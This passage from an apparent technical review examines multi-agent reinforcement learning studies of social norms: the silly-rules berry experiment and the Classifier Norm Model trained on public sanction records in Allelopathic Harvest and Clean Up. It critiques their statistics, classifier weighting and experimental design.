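| Approaching the pink berry in the empty room | −0.86 (*p* < 0.0001) | −0.46 (*p* = 0.085) |

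The correlations are strong under the important rule alone but weaker with the silly rule, where neither is statistically significant. In their 2021 manuscript, Köster and colleagues gave the figure for the full game as −0.5 rather than −0.39. They suggested the relationship might look weaker because nearly all of these populations punished a lot, leaving less variation to measure. This is plausible, and 15 populations are too few to rule it out, since a correlation of −0.39 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to slightly above zero.

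A more serious problem is that a third factor could produce these correlations. Some populations may have learned to see and move well sooner than others because of luck in their initial settings. They would then be better both at punishing early and at avoiding pink berries later, even if neither skill depended on the other. Köster and colleagues raise confounding as a problem for the full game and offer the empty-room tests as a response. These tests remove interference from other agents during measurement, but they can't change what each agent went through in training.

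The comparison between conditions is much stronger evidence. Köster and colleagues chose which populations had the silly rule, and the populations otherwise differed only by chance, so the rule very probably caused the higher earnings in the middle of training. It is less certain that better punishing was the reason. One could test this by placing some untrained agents among skilled punishers from one population and others among unskilled punishers from another, with the same taboos in both groups, and seeing which newcomers learned to avoid the poison first.

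### Practice without silliness

The second taboo is pointless, unlike the first, but adding it also doubles the number of taboo berries. None of the three conditions separates the effect of a taboo being pointless from the effect of having more taboo berries, nor does any supplementary experiment in the published paper.

Köster and colleagues don't claim that a taboo helps because it is pointless, so this weakens their account less than it may seem. The two taboos are equivalent to an agent until it works out the effects of the poison. On their account, any rule that agents often break would provide the same practice. A second important rule should help more, since agents would learn to avoid a second poison as well as to punish.

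The case for silly rules therefore depends on important rules being in short supply. Köster and colleagues argued in 2021 that adding an important rule may be difficult because someone has to understand what causes the harm, whereas a group can create silly rules "as needed". But the experiment doesn't test whether real groups have too few important rules to practise on. A village where people regularly quarrel over theft, debts and boundaries may get enough practice from those quarrels.

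A second taboo also reduces the points agents lose while experimenting with the beam. Suppose that early in training 30% of players are marked under one taboo and 50% under two. An agent that shoots a random player then loses an average of 9.5 points with one taboo and 2.5 with two. Agents with two taboos therefore have less reason to stop firing before they discover that marked players are worth hitting. This would speed up learning even if no skill transferred from one taboo to the other. In the preprint, Köster and colleagues do report that groups with two taboos began by punishing more overall, including more punishment of unmarked players.

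Marking agents at random could help distinguish these explanations. If one taboo plus occasional random marks worked as well as two taboos, the second taboo would help only by giving agents more targets to punish. A worse result, perhaps because punishment no longer depended reliably on what the target did, would suggest that the second rule itself matters.

The transfer of skill also depends heavily on the mark. Offenders change colour in the same way whichever taboo they break, so agents never need to recognise the offence itself, as human enforcers usually do. Being able to spot the wrong feathers on an arrow doesn't help someone spot a theft, although having confronted one kind of offender may make it easier to confront another. Köster and colleagues compare the mark to the rulings of Iceland's Law Speaker, who publicly declared acts unlawful and left enforcement to ordinary people. The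 comparison is apt, and it suggests that the argument applies best to groups where an institution identifies offenders and the remaining difficulty is getting them punished.

The argument that silly rules give agents practice at punishing applies best where punishing is hard. Köster and colleagues suggest that the beam could stand for something as slight as a raised eyebrow, which works by shaming the offender. That is a reasonable interpretation of the target's loss, but raising an eyebrow takes no practice. The information argument, by contrast, applies best where punishing is easy. For example, a group that punishes mostly through gossip might learn from its silly rules who still cares about enforcement without getting any better at it.

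### Other settings, and relapses

The 2020 preprint includes several tests that are missing from the published paper. Köster and colleagues varied the number of players per episode from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28, and the delay before the poison takes effect from 50 to 150 steps. They expected the silly rule to help more in crowded worlds, where an offender is always nearby, and in worlds where the poison is harder to identify.

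In all three tests, the size of the benefit varied significantly with the setting (*p* = 0.02, 0.04 and 0.004). It tended to vary in the predicted direction, but not steadily. For example, the benefit was largest with 8 players rather than with 10. Some unevenness is to be expected, because each test used 60 to 70 populations across eight or ten combinations of setting and rule, or about seven per combination.

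The choice of time bins may also have contributed. Köster and colleagues measured the benefit in the bins where they had already found it with 8 players, 24 berry types and a delay of 100. (These are bins three to five in the preprint and four to six in the published paper, with the same test statistics.) If agents learn faster or slower in another setting, the benefit there might come earlier or later and partly fall outside these bins. The tests are good evidence that the benefit depends on the environment, but weaker evidence of how the environment affects it.

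The number of berry types also affects how often agents break the rules. With 24 equally common types, an agent that eats at random breaks a single taboo once in 24 berries, and with 16 types it does so once in 16. Agents in the smaller world get more practice from the important rule alone, so adding a silly rule should help less. Köster and colleagues predicted the same result for a different reason, that the poisonous berry is easier to identify among fewer types. The test can't separate the two explanations. A world with 12 types and one taboo would match the violation rate of a world with 24 types and two, but they tested no fewer than 16 types.

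In the preprint, Köster and colleagues also report that some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately but later relapsed into punishing large numbers of unmarked players. No population with the silly rule relapsed. If this is a real effect, it might be the more valuable one, because misdirected punishment harms the group so much and because the added stability lasted beyond the middle of training. But Köster and colleagues point out that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning are often unstable, and they left the cause of the relapses to future work.

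### A temporary gain

Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than the other groups in only three of the ten time bins. After that, they still spent less time poisoned, but their total earnings were no longer significantly higher. In the 2021 manuscript, Köster and colleagues suggest that the loss from maintaining a useless rule may explain this, or that agents may have avoided poison in wasteful ways, such as moving more slowly. They describe these losses as "a strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

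The advantage is therefore speed, since groups with one taboo eventually earned about as much. They might have done so sooner if some other method had taught them to punish. How much this matters depends on how often a group has to learn enforcement from scratch. In the experiment, all twelve agents start with no knowledge, so for a long time none of them can punish well enough to teach the others. A child born into an established society, or an agent that joins a working group, starts out among others who already know how to punish. The newcomer still has to learn the skill, but the group can enforce its rules in the meantime.

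A closer human parallel might be a group that has to build enforcement from scratch, such as settlers from many places or members of a new online community, though even they would already have experience of punishing others. The experiment doesn't test how silly rules affect newcomers to an established group, or a population whose members are gradually replaced. It also uses populations of only twelve, which Köster and colleagues acknowledge is too small to represent human societies. They assume the dynamics would be similar in larger groups but say this needs testing.

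### The supplied reward, and evolution

The agents learn how to punish, but Köster and colleagues decide which behavior they will punish and reward them for doing so. An agent gains 15 points for every marked player it hits. To a reinforcement learner, a marked player is in effect a rare and valuable source of reward, much like a berry. The agent's network need not represent disapproval, and the agent would learn to punish the eating of healthy berries if Köster and colleagues marked players for that instead.

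The reward also removes the problem of why anyone would punish when it is easier to leave the task to others, which Boyd and Richerson's models set out to solve. In the berry game, those who leave it to others miss out on 15 points. This arrangement has some historical precedent, since in medieval Iceland a person could take an outlaw's property without fear of reprisal. But people who scold a stranger for wearing the wrong clothes seldom gain anything so tangible.

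Köster and colleagues write that they have not shown that punishment will evolve, and they describe the reward they supplied as "hefty". They did show that agents with more rules to practise on learn sooner that punishing certain behaviour is rewarding. They add that although simulated groups with silly rules earned more, this alone does not show that human societies developed such rules for that reason.

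They suggest three possible sources of the reward for punishing. The first is second-order punishment, combined with a slight tendency to punish whatever other people punish. They conjecture that if failing to punish also left an agent marked, agents would learn to punish that too. The second is that people first punished wrongdoers to help a victim retaliate, and the victim rewarded them for it. The third comes from a 2010 model by Boyd and two colleagues, in which people signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only when enough others signal the same. The berry experiment includes none of these.

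A further objection applies to silly rules in particular. Even if a silly rule benefits the group, someone who ignores it while enforcing the important rules would save effort and might do better than the rest. Such people could become more common over time, and the silly rule would disappear. Köster and colleagues accept that a full evolutionary account must show that this individual advantage doesn't outweigh the benefit to the group.

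They reply that selection may not act on rules one at a time. On their account, the trait that matters is a general inclination to punish whatever the group treats as punishable. Someone with that inclination doesn't sort rules into silly and important before acting, and often couldn't. The important evolutionary step would then be from no enforced rules to some, and the difference between one taboo and two would matter much less.

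This reply works if people, like the agents in the game, can't easily tell which rules are silly. It is less convincing where they can, and people often treat rules about dress as less serious than rules about violence and may stop enforcing dress rules when doing so becomes a burden. Köster and colleagues point to research on "tight" and "loose" societies, which differ in how strong their norms and sanctions are across a wide range of behaviour. These differences would fit a general inclination to enforce norms, but they could also arise if some societies face more situations in which strict rules are useful.

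No other research group appears to have published a replication of the berry experiment. Later work has mostly assumed that silly rules have value. *Reading the Room* (2026), a study of language models, cites theoretical and modelling work for the claim that such rules help to stabilise social order. It uses invented ones because they can't have appeared in a model's training data.

Joel Leibo, who worked on the berry experiment, has since helped develop an explanation of arbitrary norms that doesn't require them to be useful. Leibo and colleagues argue, as Boyd and Richerson did, that a group can come to punish almost anything. Their reason is that an arbitrary pattern of sanctioning can become conventional. This is compatible with the berry experiment, since a rule that arose by accident might still give people practice at following and enforcing rules. But it means that the large number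 of silly rules in human societies is not, on its own, evidence that they do any good.

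## 2021–2023: An agent that learns what its group punishes

In the berry game, Köster and colleagues chose the taboos, and the game marked agents that broke them. Vinitsky and colleagues removed this hand-written classification. In their games, an act becomes a transgression only when the group has punished similar acts before, and each agent has to learn from past punishments which acts those are.

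The agents also have no established norm to discover. They all start untrained, punish each other more or less at random, and learn from the resulting record while still adding to it. The driver in the new city has an easier task because the other drivers settled on their customs before she arrived. *NormGym* (2026), a later grid world with public sanctions, is closer to her situation because its newcomer enters a community that already has a hidden norm.

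In Vinitsky and colleagues' game, agents change colour according to the work they did last, such as planting red berries, and agents that eat without working tend to turn grey. Unlike the mark in the berry game, the colour shows only what the agent has been doing, and the group may come to punish grey agents, red agents or neither.

### Why sanctions and not rewards

Learning agents that share no information usually fail to resolve social dilemmas, so the designer must decide what they share. Many systems train all the agents together in a simulator, where each can learn from what the others observe, and then release them to act separately. Other systems let agents keep learning after release but give them access to each other's policies or rewards.

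Driving illustrates why Vinitsky and colleagues object to publishing rewards. A car company may want to change its cars' reward function without disturbing everyone else's cars. It may regard the function as a trade secret, or privacy rules may forbid it to publish one built from its customers' data. Human drivers have no numerical reward to publish, but they can honk at a self-driving car, and the car can honk back. If a database stored these sanctions, a car could use it to adapt to the driving customs of another city.

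Publishing sanctions keeps agents' rewards private but reveals a good deal of what they observe. To learn from a punishment, other agents have to know what provoked it, so the record includes what the punisher saw. For self-driving cars that punish each other by honking, that would mean footage from every car within earshot of another, whether or not anyone honked. In the most general version of the model, the record contains the punisher's whole history of observations and actions. With enough of these histories, a competitor could probably train a fair imitation of the car's policy. The agents in the experiments, however, publish only one image per event.

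### The public record

Vinitsky and colleagues define a *Markov game with public sanctions* by adding three things to an ordinary Markov game, along with a rule for broadcasting them:

- *Sanctioning opportunities*: in each state *s*, a set of pairs (*i*, *j*) such that agent *i* could sanction agent *j* with its next action.
- *Context*, *c*: the information that agent *i* had when it decided whether to do so.
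- *Outcome*, *z*: 1 if agent *i* punished agent *j*, and 0 if it did not.

At each time step, every player receives its own observation as before, and a list of entries (*i*, *j*, *c*, *z*) covering every sanctioning opportunity of the previous step. In these games, an opportunity exists when one agent has another within range of its beam and can fire. An agent can't fire for a short time after each shot.

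In an invented example, the list for one step might contain these three entries:

| Could punish | Target | What the first agent saw | What it did | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | A grey agent beside a berry | Fired at it | 1 |
| Agent 3 | Agent 2 | A grey agent beside a berry | Walked on | 0 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 4 | A red agent planting | Ate the berry | 0 |

Agent 5, on the far side of the map, receives all three entries although it saw none of this happen.

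If five agents surround a free rider and only one fires, the record contains four approvals, because *z* = 0 counts as approval whatever the reason for not firing. The recorded punishment rate can therefore be low even when the whole group objects to a behavior, and a learner that inferred a norm only when agents punished in most of the cases where they could might never find one.

### Learning to predict punishment

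Vinitsky and colleagues call their agent the *Classifier Norm Model* (CNM). It consists of two neural networks, a policy and a classifier, that share no layers. The policy chooses actions. The classifier takes the context *c*, here a single image, and outputs a number Ψ(*c*) between 0 and 1. The number is higher the more the context resembles those in which agents have punished others. Each of the sixteen agents trains its own classifier to estimate what the group disapproves of, but they all learn from the same public record.

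To train the classifier, the program cuts each episode into segments of 100 steps. With sixteen agents, a segment yields up to 1,600 labelled events. The program randomly draws 32 of these events that ended in punishment and 1,024 that did not.

Training minimizes a *cross-entropy loss*, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits what happened. An event that ended in punishment adds −log Ψ(*c*), and any other event adds −log(1 − Ψ(*c*)). If the classifier outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when punishment follows and 2.3 when it doesn't, so training lowers the output in the second case much more than it raises it in the first. Across many events with the same context, the unweighted average loss is lowest when the output equals the proportion that ended in punishment.

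The main text of Vinitsky and colleagues gives this plain average. Their appendix, which describes the training they carried out, instead averages the two kinds of event separately and adds the results:

loss = −(1/32) Σ log Ψ(*c*) − (1/1024) Σ log(1 − Ψ(*c*))

The first sum covers the punished events and the second covers the unpunished ones. (The program also multiplies the total by a constant, which affects only the speed of learning.) Each punished event now has as much weight as 32 unpunished ones. This weighting changes what the classifier's output means.

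### What "disapproved" means

An agent treats a context as disapproved if Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5. Under the plain average, the group would have to punish in that context at least half the time, so hardly any context would count as disapproved in a group that seldom punishes.

Suppose instead that the two kinds of event have equal total weight. Let *m* be the proportion of all sanctioning opportunities that end in punishment, and *q* the proportion in one particular context. The part of the expected loss that comes from this context is then proportional to

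−(*q*/*m*) log Ψ − ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*)) log(1 − Ψ)

which is lowest when

Ψ = (*q*/*m*) / [*q*/*m* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*)]

This is at least 0.5 exactly when *q* is at least *m*. The classifier therefore labels a context as disapproved when agents punish more often in it than on average.

The same relation appears in work on other rare events. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi) derives an equivalent formula for problems such as fraud detection, where practitioners often discard legitimate transactions until the two classes are equal in size. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) uses the relation in reverse, leaving the data unbalanced and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to the rare class's share of the data (*m* above).

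As an invented example, suppose the target is a free rider in 250 of 1,000 sanctioning opportunities and a worker in the other 750.

| Target | Opportunities | Punishments | Rate | Classifier output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 250 | 15 | 6% | 0.67 | Disapproved |
| Workers | 750 | 15 | 2% | 0.40 | Approved |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | | |

Free riders make up half of the punished cases in this group but only about 24% of the unpunished ones (235 of 970). If the two sets are given equal weight, a free rider is about twice as likely to come from the punished set as from the unpunished one, a probability of about 0.67 (0.5/(0.5 + 0.24)). A human observer might well conclude that the group has no norm about free riding, because free riders escape punishment 94% of the time and half of all punishments fall on workers.

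Balancing also makes the gap between the two outputs larger than the gap between the underlying rates. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues show that this happens whenever two rates are low and close together, and that the wider gap can make them easier to rank correctly. They also warn that discarding data makes the estimates noisier. The CNM discards relatively little, but 32 punished events carry half the weight in each update, so a few unusual punishments can change the classifier a lot.

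The classifier's label depends on how often agents punish in one context relative to others, so its outputs would hardly change if the group punished half as often in every context. It will tend to label contexts with more punishment as disapproved, even if the difference has nothing to do with disapproval. For example, an agent that fires at a rival to get a berry leaves the same entry in the record as one that fires at an idler. If agents fire at rivals for berries often enough, the classifier will learn to label standing near a berry as disapproved.

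### From prediction to punishment

The agent reduces the classifier's output to a yes or no and feeds it into the policy network, between the layers that process the image and the layer that serves as memory. Training the policy can't alter the classifier. Otherwise, an agent might learn to "predict" that the group disapproves of whoever the agent wants to shoot. The agent's shots still enter the public record and make up about a sixteenth of the evidence if all sixteen agents fire equally often.

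Knowing what the group punishes gives an agent no reason to punish it too. Vinitsky and colleagues supply the reason with a pseudoreward, an internal reward that doesn't count towards the agent's score in the game:

| Agent's action | Classifier's label | Pseudoreward |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes | Disapproved | +α |
| Punishes | Approved | −β |
| Doesn't punish | Either | 0 |

The agent learns to maximize the discounted sum of its game rewards and pseudorewards. In the main experiments β is twice α, so an agent that fired at everyone regardless of the label would gain only if more than two thirds of its targets were disapproved. But because the policy receives the label as an input, the agent can learn to fire only when the label is "disapproved".

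Vinitsky and colleagues used pseudorewards of different sizes in their two games. In the first, where agents plant and eat berries, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. An agent therefore has little reason to go out of its way to punish, and it can gain overall by shooting an approved rival if this secures a berry. In the second, where agents clean up pollution so that apples will grow, α is 1 and β is 2. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent that shoots an approved rival to get one loses more than it gains.

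Agents learn to comply as they did in the berry game, by being punished when they don't, because the pseudoreward does not concern their own conduct. One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a temporary mark on it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps. If agents keep hitting free riders, each free rider gradually learns that it does better by working.

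The classifier plays no direct part in how an agent learns to avoid punishment. It judges other agents as they appear to a potential punisher. To apply it to its own behaviour, an agent would have to predict how it looks to others, and the design has no such step. A CNM agent therefore learns whom to punish by watching the whole group, but it learns what to avoid mainly by being punished itself. A person, by contrast, will usually think twice about washing her car on a Sunday after seeing a neighbour scolded for it.

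In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, a single process governs both how a person behaves and what she criticizes in others, so hearing about a sanction changes both. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier statement of the theory, describes the CNM's learned classifier as compatible with this view, because a model that predicts behaviour from memories of past sanctions already classifies behaviour implicitly.

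### How a weak tendency becomes a rule

In the illustration, agents began by punishing free riders 6% of the time and workers 2%. The classifier turns this difference into two labels, so an agent now gains α for each hit on a free rider and loses β for each hit on a worker. Suppose agents respond by punishing free riders 30% of the time and workers 1%. The classifier's output then rises from 0.67 to 0.83 for free riders and falls from 0.40 to 0.10 for workers, and the record of punishments looks much more like a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect.

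The effect is strong partly because the threshold discards the size of the difference, so an agent receives the same α whether the classifier's output is 0.51 or 0.99. Another reason is that all the classifiers learn from one record. They will mostly agree, so a free rider can expect the same response from everyone it meets.

Neither the loss nor the pseudoreward includes the group's welfare, so the process would work just as well in the opposite direction. If agents happened to start by punishing workers 3.2% of the time and free riders 2.4%, the average would again be 3%. The outputs would be about 0.52 for workers and 0.44 for free riders, and agents would start to earn α for punishing work. With a difference this small, some classifiers would probably get it wrong at first, so the bandwagon might start slowly or not at all. Still, chance in early training can decide which norm a group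 gets. Boyd and Richerson also concluded that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour, but through evolution rather than learning.

The label is relative, so it also depends on how common each kind of behaviour is. In the next table, the punishment rates stay at 6% for free riders and 2% for workers, and only the proportion of opportunities that involve free riders changes.

| Free riders' share of opportunities | Average punishment rate | Output for free riders | Output for workers |
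|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 3.0% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 2.04% | 0.75 | 0.49 |

When nearly everyone is a free rider, as one would expect early in training, punishment of free riders is necessarily close to the average. The classifier's output is then only just above the threshold, and a small error would turn disapproval into approval. The evidence against free riding is therefore weakest at the stage when the group most needs a norm against it. The last row shows the opposite problem, where nearly everyone works, punishment of workers is close to the average, and a small error could make work look disapproved.

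### Why the classifier stops learning

Vinitsky and colleagues update the classifier only during the first part of training and then freeze it. According to the appendix, they freeze it after 100 million steps in the berry-planting game and 50 million in the pollution game, though the main text gives 50 million for the berry-planting game. After that, the agents keep learning how to act, but each agent's idea of what the group disapproves of stays fixed.

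One reason is that when a norm works, the forbidden act disappears from the record, and so do examples of its punishment. A neural network that trains only on recent data can lose what it learned from earlier data, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The classifier might then stop labeling free riding as disapproved, the agents would lose their reason to punish it, and free riding could return.

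Vinitsky and colleagues offer another explanation. Agents may stop free riding sooner than they stop firing stray shots, which come partly from the random exploration that reinforcement learning requires. The record then consists mostly of workers, a few of whom get hit, and the classifier may learn to recommend punishing workers. The researchers could not determine which explanation is right.

The relative threshold makes this second explanation more plausible. Suppose agents hit workers standing beside a ripe berry 2.5% of the time, a little more than other workers. When free riders account for 25% of opportunities, this rate is below average, and the output is about 0.45. When they account for 1%, the rate is above average, and the output rises to about 0.55. Agents would then earn α for hitting productive workers who had done nothing new. If this happens, giving the classifier a better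 memory would not be enough to solve the problem.

To choose when to freeze the classifier, Vinitsky and colleagues first let it learn without a limit and noted when its *balanced accuracy* passed 0.9. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of punishments and the proportion of non-punishments that the classifier predicts correctly. This measure suits the training method because *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that training with equal weights leads to the best achievable balanced accuracy, given enough data and under mild conditions.

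A high score also depends on how consistently the group punishes. If agents punish free riders 6% of the time and workers 2%, a classifier that knows only who is a free rider and who is a worker can score at most about 0.63. If the rates are 30% and 1%, the maximum is about 0.86. A score above 0.9 therefore shows that the agents have started to punish predictably, so this is a sensible time to fix the norm.

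But a frozen agent no longer learns norms. If the group later changed what it punished, or if someone moved the agent to another group, it would keep judging people by the old standard. This weakens two of the reasons Vinitsky and colleagues give for the approach: that agents could keep learning throughout deployment and that cars could adapt to local customs. A public database might partly help, since an agent could keep retraining on old cases along with new ones. That would help with forgetting, though perhaps not with stray shots at workers, and the agent would still have to decide when an old case no longer counted.

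### What the designers build in

The model stipulates which events count as sanctions and assumes that this is common knowledge, so the agents don't have to learn it. Unlike a driver, who can usually tell a honk meant as a rebuke from a warning, the CNM can't distinguish a shot fired as a rebuke from one fired to get a berry. The design relies on the competitive shots averaging out.

The model also assumes that one image is enough to judge someone. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to seeing a child with chocolate all over its face and concluding that it stole a cookie, without having seen the theft. In their games, an agent's colour provides this kind of evidence. But a single image would rarely show that someone has jumped a queue, broken a promise or failed to repay a loan. It would also rarely show that someone has just declined to punish an offender, so these agents could hardly learn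 to punish non-punishers, as people do in Boyd and Richerson's second model. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier given short video clips could learn a wider range of norms.

The largest assumption is that agents want to punish what their group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues base this on research suggesting that people have such a motive. As in the berry game, the designers reward agents for punishing, but here the group's own record determines which punishments are rewarded. Why anyone would take on the work of punishing remains an open question.

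The question matters because Vinitsky and colleagues have in mind applications in which competing companies design the agents. An agent without the pseudoreward would still learn to comply, because others would punish it when it didn't, and it would spend no time punishing anyone. A car company would have little commercial reason to build the motive to punish into its own cars if its competitors' cars already honked at violators.

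## How the norm-classifying agents fared in two shared-resource games

Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of CNM agents with groups of ordinary reinforcement learners in the berry-planting game and the pollution game. In both games, a group does best if its members all do the same kind of work, but each member would rather eat than work. The CNM groups earned more on average in both games, although some settled on a norm that was worse for them than another would have been.

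### Allelopathic Harvest

Allelopathic Harvest is named after allelopathy, the suppression of one plant by chemicals from another. In the game, red, green and blue berries suppress each other. Sixteen agents share a grid with 384 berry patches, divided among the three colours. An agent that walks off one side of the grid reappears on the opposite side. Each agent sees nine cells ahead, one behind and five to either side.

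An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it and earns 2 points if the berry is its favourite colour and 1 point otherwise. Eight agents prefer red, eight prefer green and none prefer blue. Each agent has three planting beams, one per colour. A beam reaches three cells and changes the first berry it hits to the beam's colour.

At each time step, an empty patch produces a ripe berry with probability 0.0000025 × *c*, where *c* is the number of patches of that colour. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a public version of the game with 348 patches, twice the ripening rate and episodes of 2,000 steps. It also specifies that agents can replant only unripe berries.

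The next table shows what Vinitsky and colleagues' growth rule implies for a 2,000-step episode in which agents eat every berry as it ripens and take equal shares.

| Patches | Berries eaten | Points per agent that prefers red | Points per agent that prefers green | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 246 | 20 | 20 | 328 |
| 50% red, 25% green, 25% blue | 276 | 29 | 20 | 392 |
| 80% red, 10% green, 10% blue | 487 | 60 | 31 | 726 |
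| All red | 737 | 92 | 46 | 1,106 |
| All blue | 737 | 46 | 46 | 737 |

Agents that prefer green would do much better in an all-red world than in an even mix. But they gain nothing from the first half of that shift, because the extra berries only make up for the green ones they lose.

The start-up problem is that early planting mostly converts one group's favourite berries into the other's. If an agent turns one green patch red at the start of an evenly mixed episode, about 1.3 more red berries will ripen and 1.3 fewer green ones. An agent that prefers green may well turn the patch back, wasting both agents' time. Once 300 patches are red, turning one of the 42 remaining green patches red adds about 2.6 berries in total, but the planter can expect only a sixteenth of them. An agent that never plants gets the same share, which is the free-rider problem.

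In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) introduced the game with 24 players and five colours, and used it to separate these two problems. When all the players preferred the same colour, ordinary learners still stopped planting it once it made up about 58% of the berries, because each did better by harvesting and leaving the planting to others. When the players were split into four equal groups that each preferred a different colour, they ate less and zapped each other more.

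In longer training, with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 players, the groups that preferred blue and yellow eventually learned to plant red, the largest group's favourite. So ordinary learners without a classifier can form a convention that goes against some members' preferences, at least when one group is much larger than the rest. The later version splits preferences evenly between red and green, so there is no much larger group to help learners settle on a colour.

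### Coloured workers and grey free riders

Agents start grey. An agent that plants a berry takes that berry's colour, so others can see which colour it supports. Each time it eats a berry, it turns grey again with probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is the share of patches that have the most common colour. On average, a planter turns grey after eating 1.5 berries when the colours are evenly mixed, and after ten when 90% of the patches are one colour.

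Vinitsky and colleagues added this sliding probability to fix a problem in an earlier version. When nearly all the patches were already the same colour, there was little left to plant, and agents that had done their share looked like free riders as soon as they ate. Under the norm, they learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid being mistaken for free riders, which wasted time and may have undone useful planting. The researchers solved the problem by changing how the game coloured the agents, since the classifier relied only on what was visible.

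The zapping beam covers a three-by-three block of cells directly ahead of the agent, and the first agent in its path blocks it. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it for 50. A second hit while the target is marked takes away 10 points and removes the target, which sees only a black screen until it returns.

The target therefore loses only time from the first hit, but the second takes away 10 points, as much as five favourite berries are worth. For an agent that prefers green in an all-red world, that is over a fifth of what it could earn in the whole episode. In the Melting Pot version, the beam recharges in four steps, so a punisher could apparently land both hits itself while the target is still frozen.

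### Clean Up with a start-up problem

In the standard Clean Up game, seven players eat apples that grow in an orchard, and pollution builds up in a nearby river. Fewer apples grow as the river gets dirtier, and none grow once pollution passes a certain level. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, while the others stay and eat. This is a free-rider problem, but any cleaning helps, so players don't need to agree on what to clean.

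The version that Vinitsky and colleagues built has two types of pollution. Apple growth depends on the ratio between them, and no apples grow if agents clean both types equally. The agents therefore have to choose one type to clean, leave the other, and share the work. A cleaning beam reaches three cells and removes the first pollution it hits. A cleaned tile stays clean for a while, after which pollution has a 5% chance of returning.

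An apple is worth 1 point to every agent, so unlike in the berry game, no agent has a reason to prefer one choice to the other. An agent shows the colour of the pollution it last cleaned, and turns grey if it eats 21 apples in a row without cleaning. It could therefore keep its colour by cleaning one tile for every 20 apples, which is the most cleaning that a norm against grey agents can enforce.

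The growth formula in their appendix doesn't match this description. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two types' shares of the remaining pollution, it gives the probability that an apple grows at a site as

0.05 × (1 − 0.25 × (*p*₁*p*₂)¹⁰)

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is never more than 0.25, and its tenth power is less than a millionth, so this probability is practically 0.05 whatever the agents clean, and there would be no start-up problem. The formula is probably a misprint. If the product were divided by 0.25 before being raised to the tenth power, growth would be zero at an even split, a third of its maximum at 60:40 and over four fifths at 70:30, which would fit the description.

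### Higher returns

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times with CNM agents and 20 times with ordinary learners, and Clean Up ten times with each. Both kinds of agent learn their policies with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the ordinary learners have no classifier and get no pseudoreward.

In the berry game, the classifier raised the average share of the most common colour above 50%, measured over the second half of each episode, and the groups earned more in total. In Clean Up, CNM agents favoured one type of pollution over the other and again earned more. These gains are net of the points agents lose when others zap them and any berries or apples they miss while frozen.

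Individual groups could be far from the average of just over half. According to the table above, a group that stopped at 50% red would earn only about a fifth more than one with an even mix, while a group at 80% would earn more than twice as much as the even mix. Some CNM groups got close to a single colour, and they probably account for much of the improvement. Others stayed nearer the middle, and one began to cooperate but later returned to complete free riding.

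Part of this variation comes from the training settings. Each run used its own learning rate and its own bonus for encouraging exploration, each drawn from a range whose highest value is ten times its lowest. A group may have failed because its learning rate was unsuitable rather than because its early punishments happened to steer agents toward the wrong behavior. Both kinds of agent used the same ranges, so this doesn't bias the comparison between them.

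The ordinary learner is a weak baseline, however. *Melting Pot 2.0* found that in the standard version of Clean Up, only agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward learned to do significantly better than random. Vinitsky and colleagues want public sanctions to replace this kind of reward sharing, but they didn't compare the two. Their results show that sharing sanctions is better than sharing nothing, but not how much a group loses by keeping its rewards private.

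The comparison also changes two things, since CNM agents have both a learned classifier and a reason to punish. It would have been useful to include a third group whose fixed rule gave them the pseudoreward for punishing grey agents, as agents in the earlier berry game received it for punishing marked ones. If that group had done as well as the CNM agents, the benefit would come from rewarding punishment, and learning the norm would matter mainly because the designer wouldn't have to write the rule.

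### Signs that a norm had formed

Because agents could earn more without having a norm, Vinitsky and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers could predict punishment, whether planting became stable, and whether agents punished those who departed from the common pattern.

The classifiers soon reached a high balanced accuracy, although they saw only one image per event. The researchers infer that early punishment followed simple patterns, such as firing at rivals near berries or at agents of a particular colour. They also trained a classifier that had no influence on the agents. When they switched on the pseudorewards, accuracy quickly settled at a high level because the agents began to behave as the classifiers predicted. Accuracy stayed fairly high after the classifiers stopped learning, so the pattern of punishment didn't drift much.

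To follow the planting, Vinitsky and colleagues plotted each group as a moving point in a triangle. The centre represents equal shares of red, green and blue, and each corner represents a single colour. Groups with the classifier moved from the centre towards the corners, mostly within the first 100 million steps of training. Those that reached a corner changed little over the next few hundred million steps. A group can be at the centre either because nobody plants or because its members keep undoing each other's planting, and the plot doesn't show which.

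For the third sign, the researchers calculated how likely an agent of each colour was to get zapped. They used Bayes' rule:

P(zapped | colour) = P(colour | zapped) × P(zapped) / P(colour)

Suppose the average agent has a 2% chance of being hit in some period. If grey agents make up 30% of the population but 60% of those hit, a grey agent's chance is 0.6 × 2% / 0.3, or 4%. If agents of the dominant colour make up 60% of the population but 20% of those hit, their chance is about 0.7%. A grey agent that starts planting the dominant colour would therefore cut its risk by five sixths.

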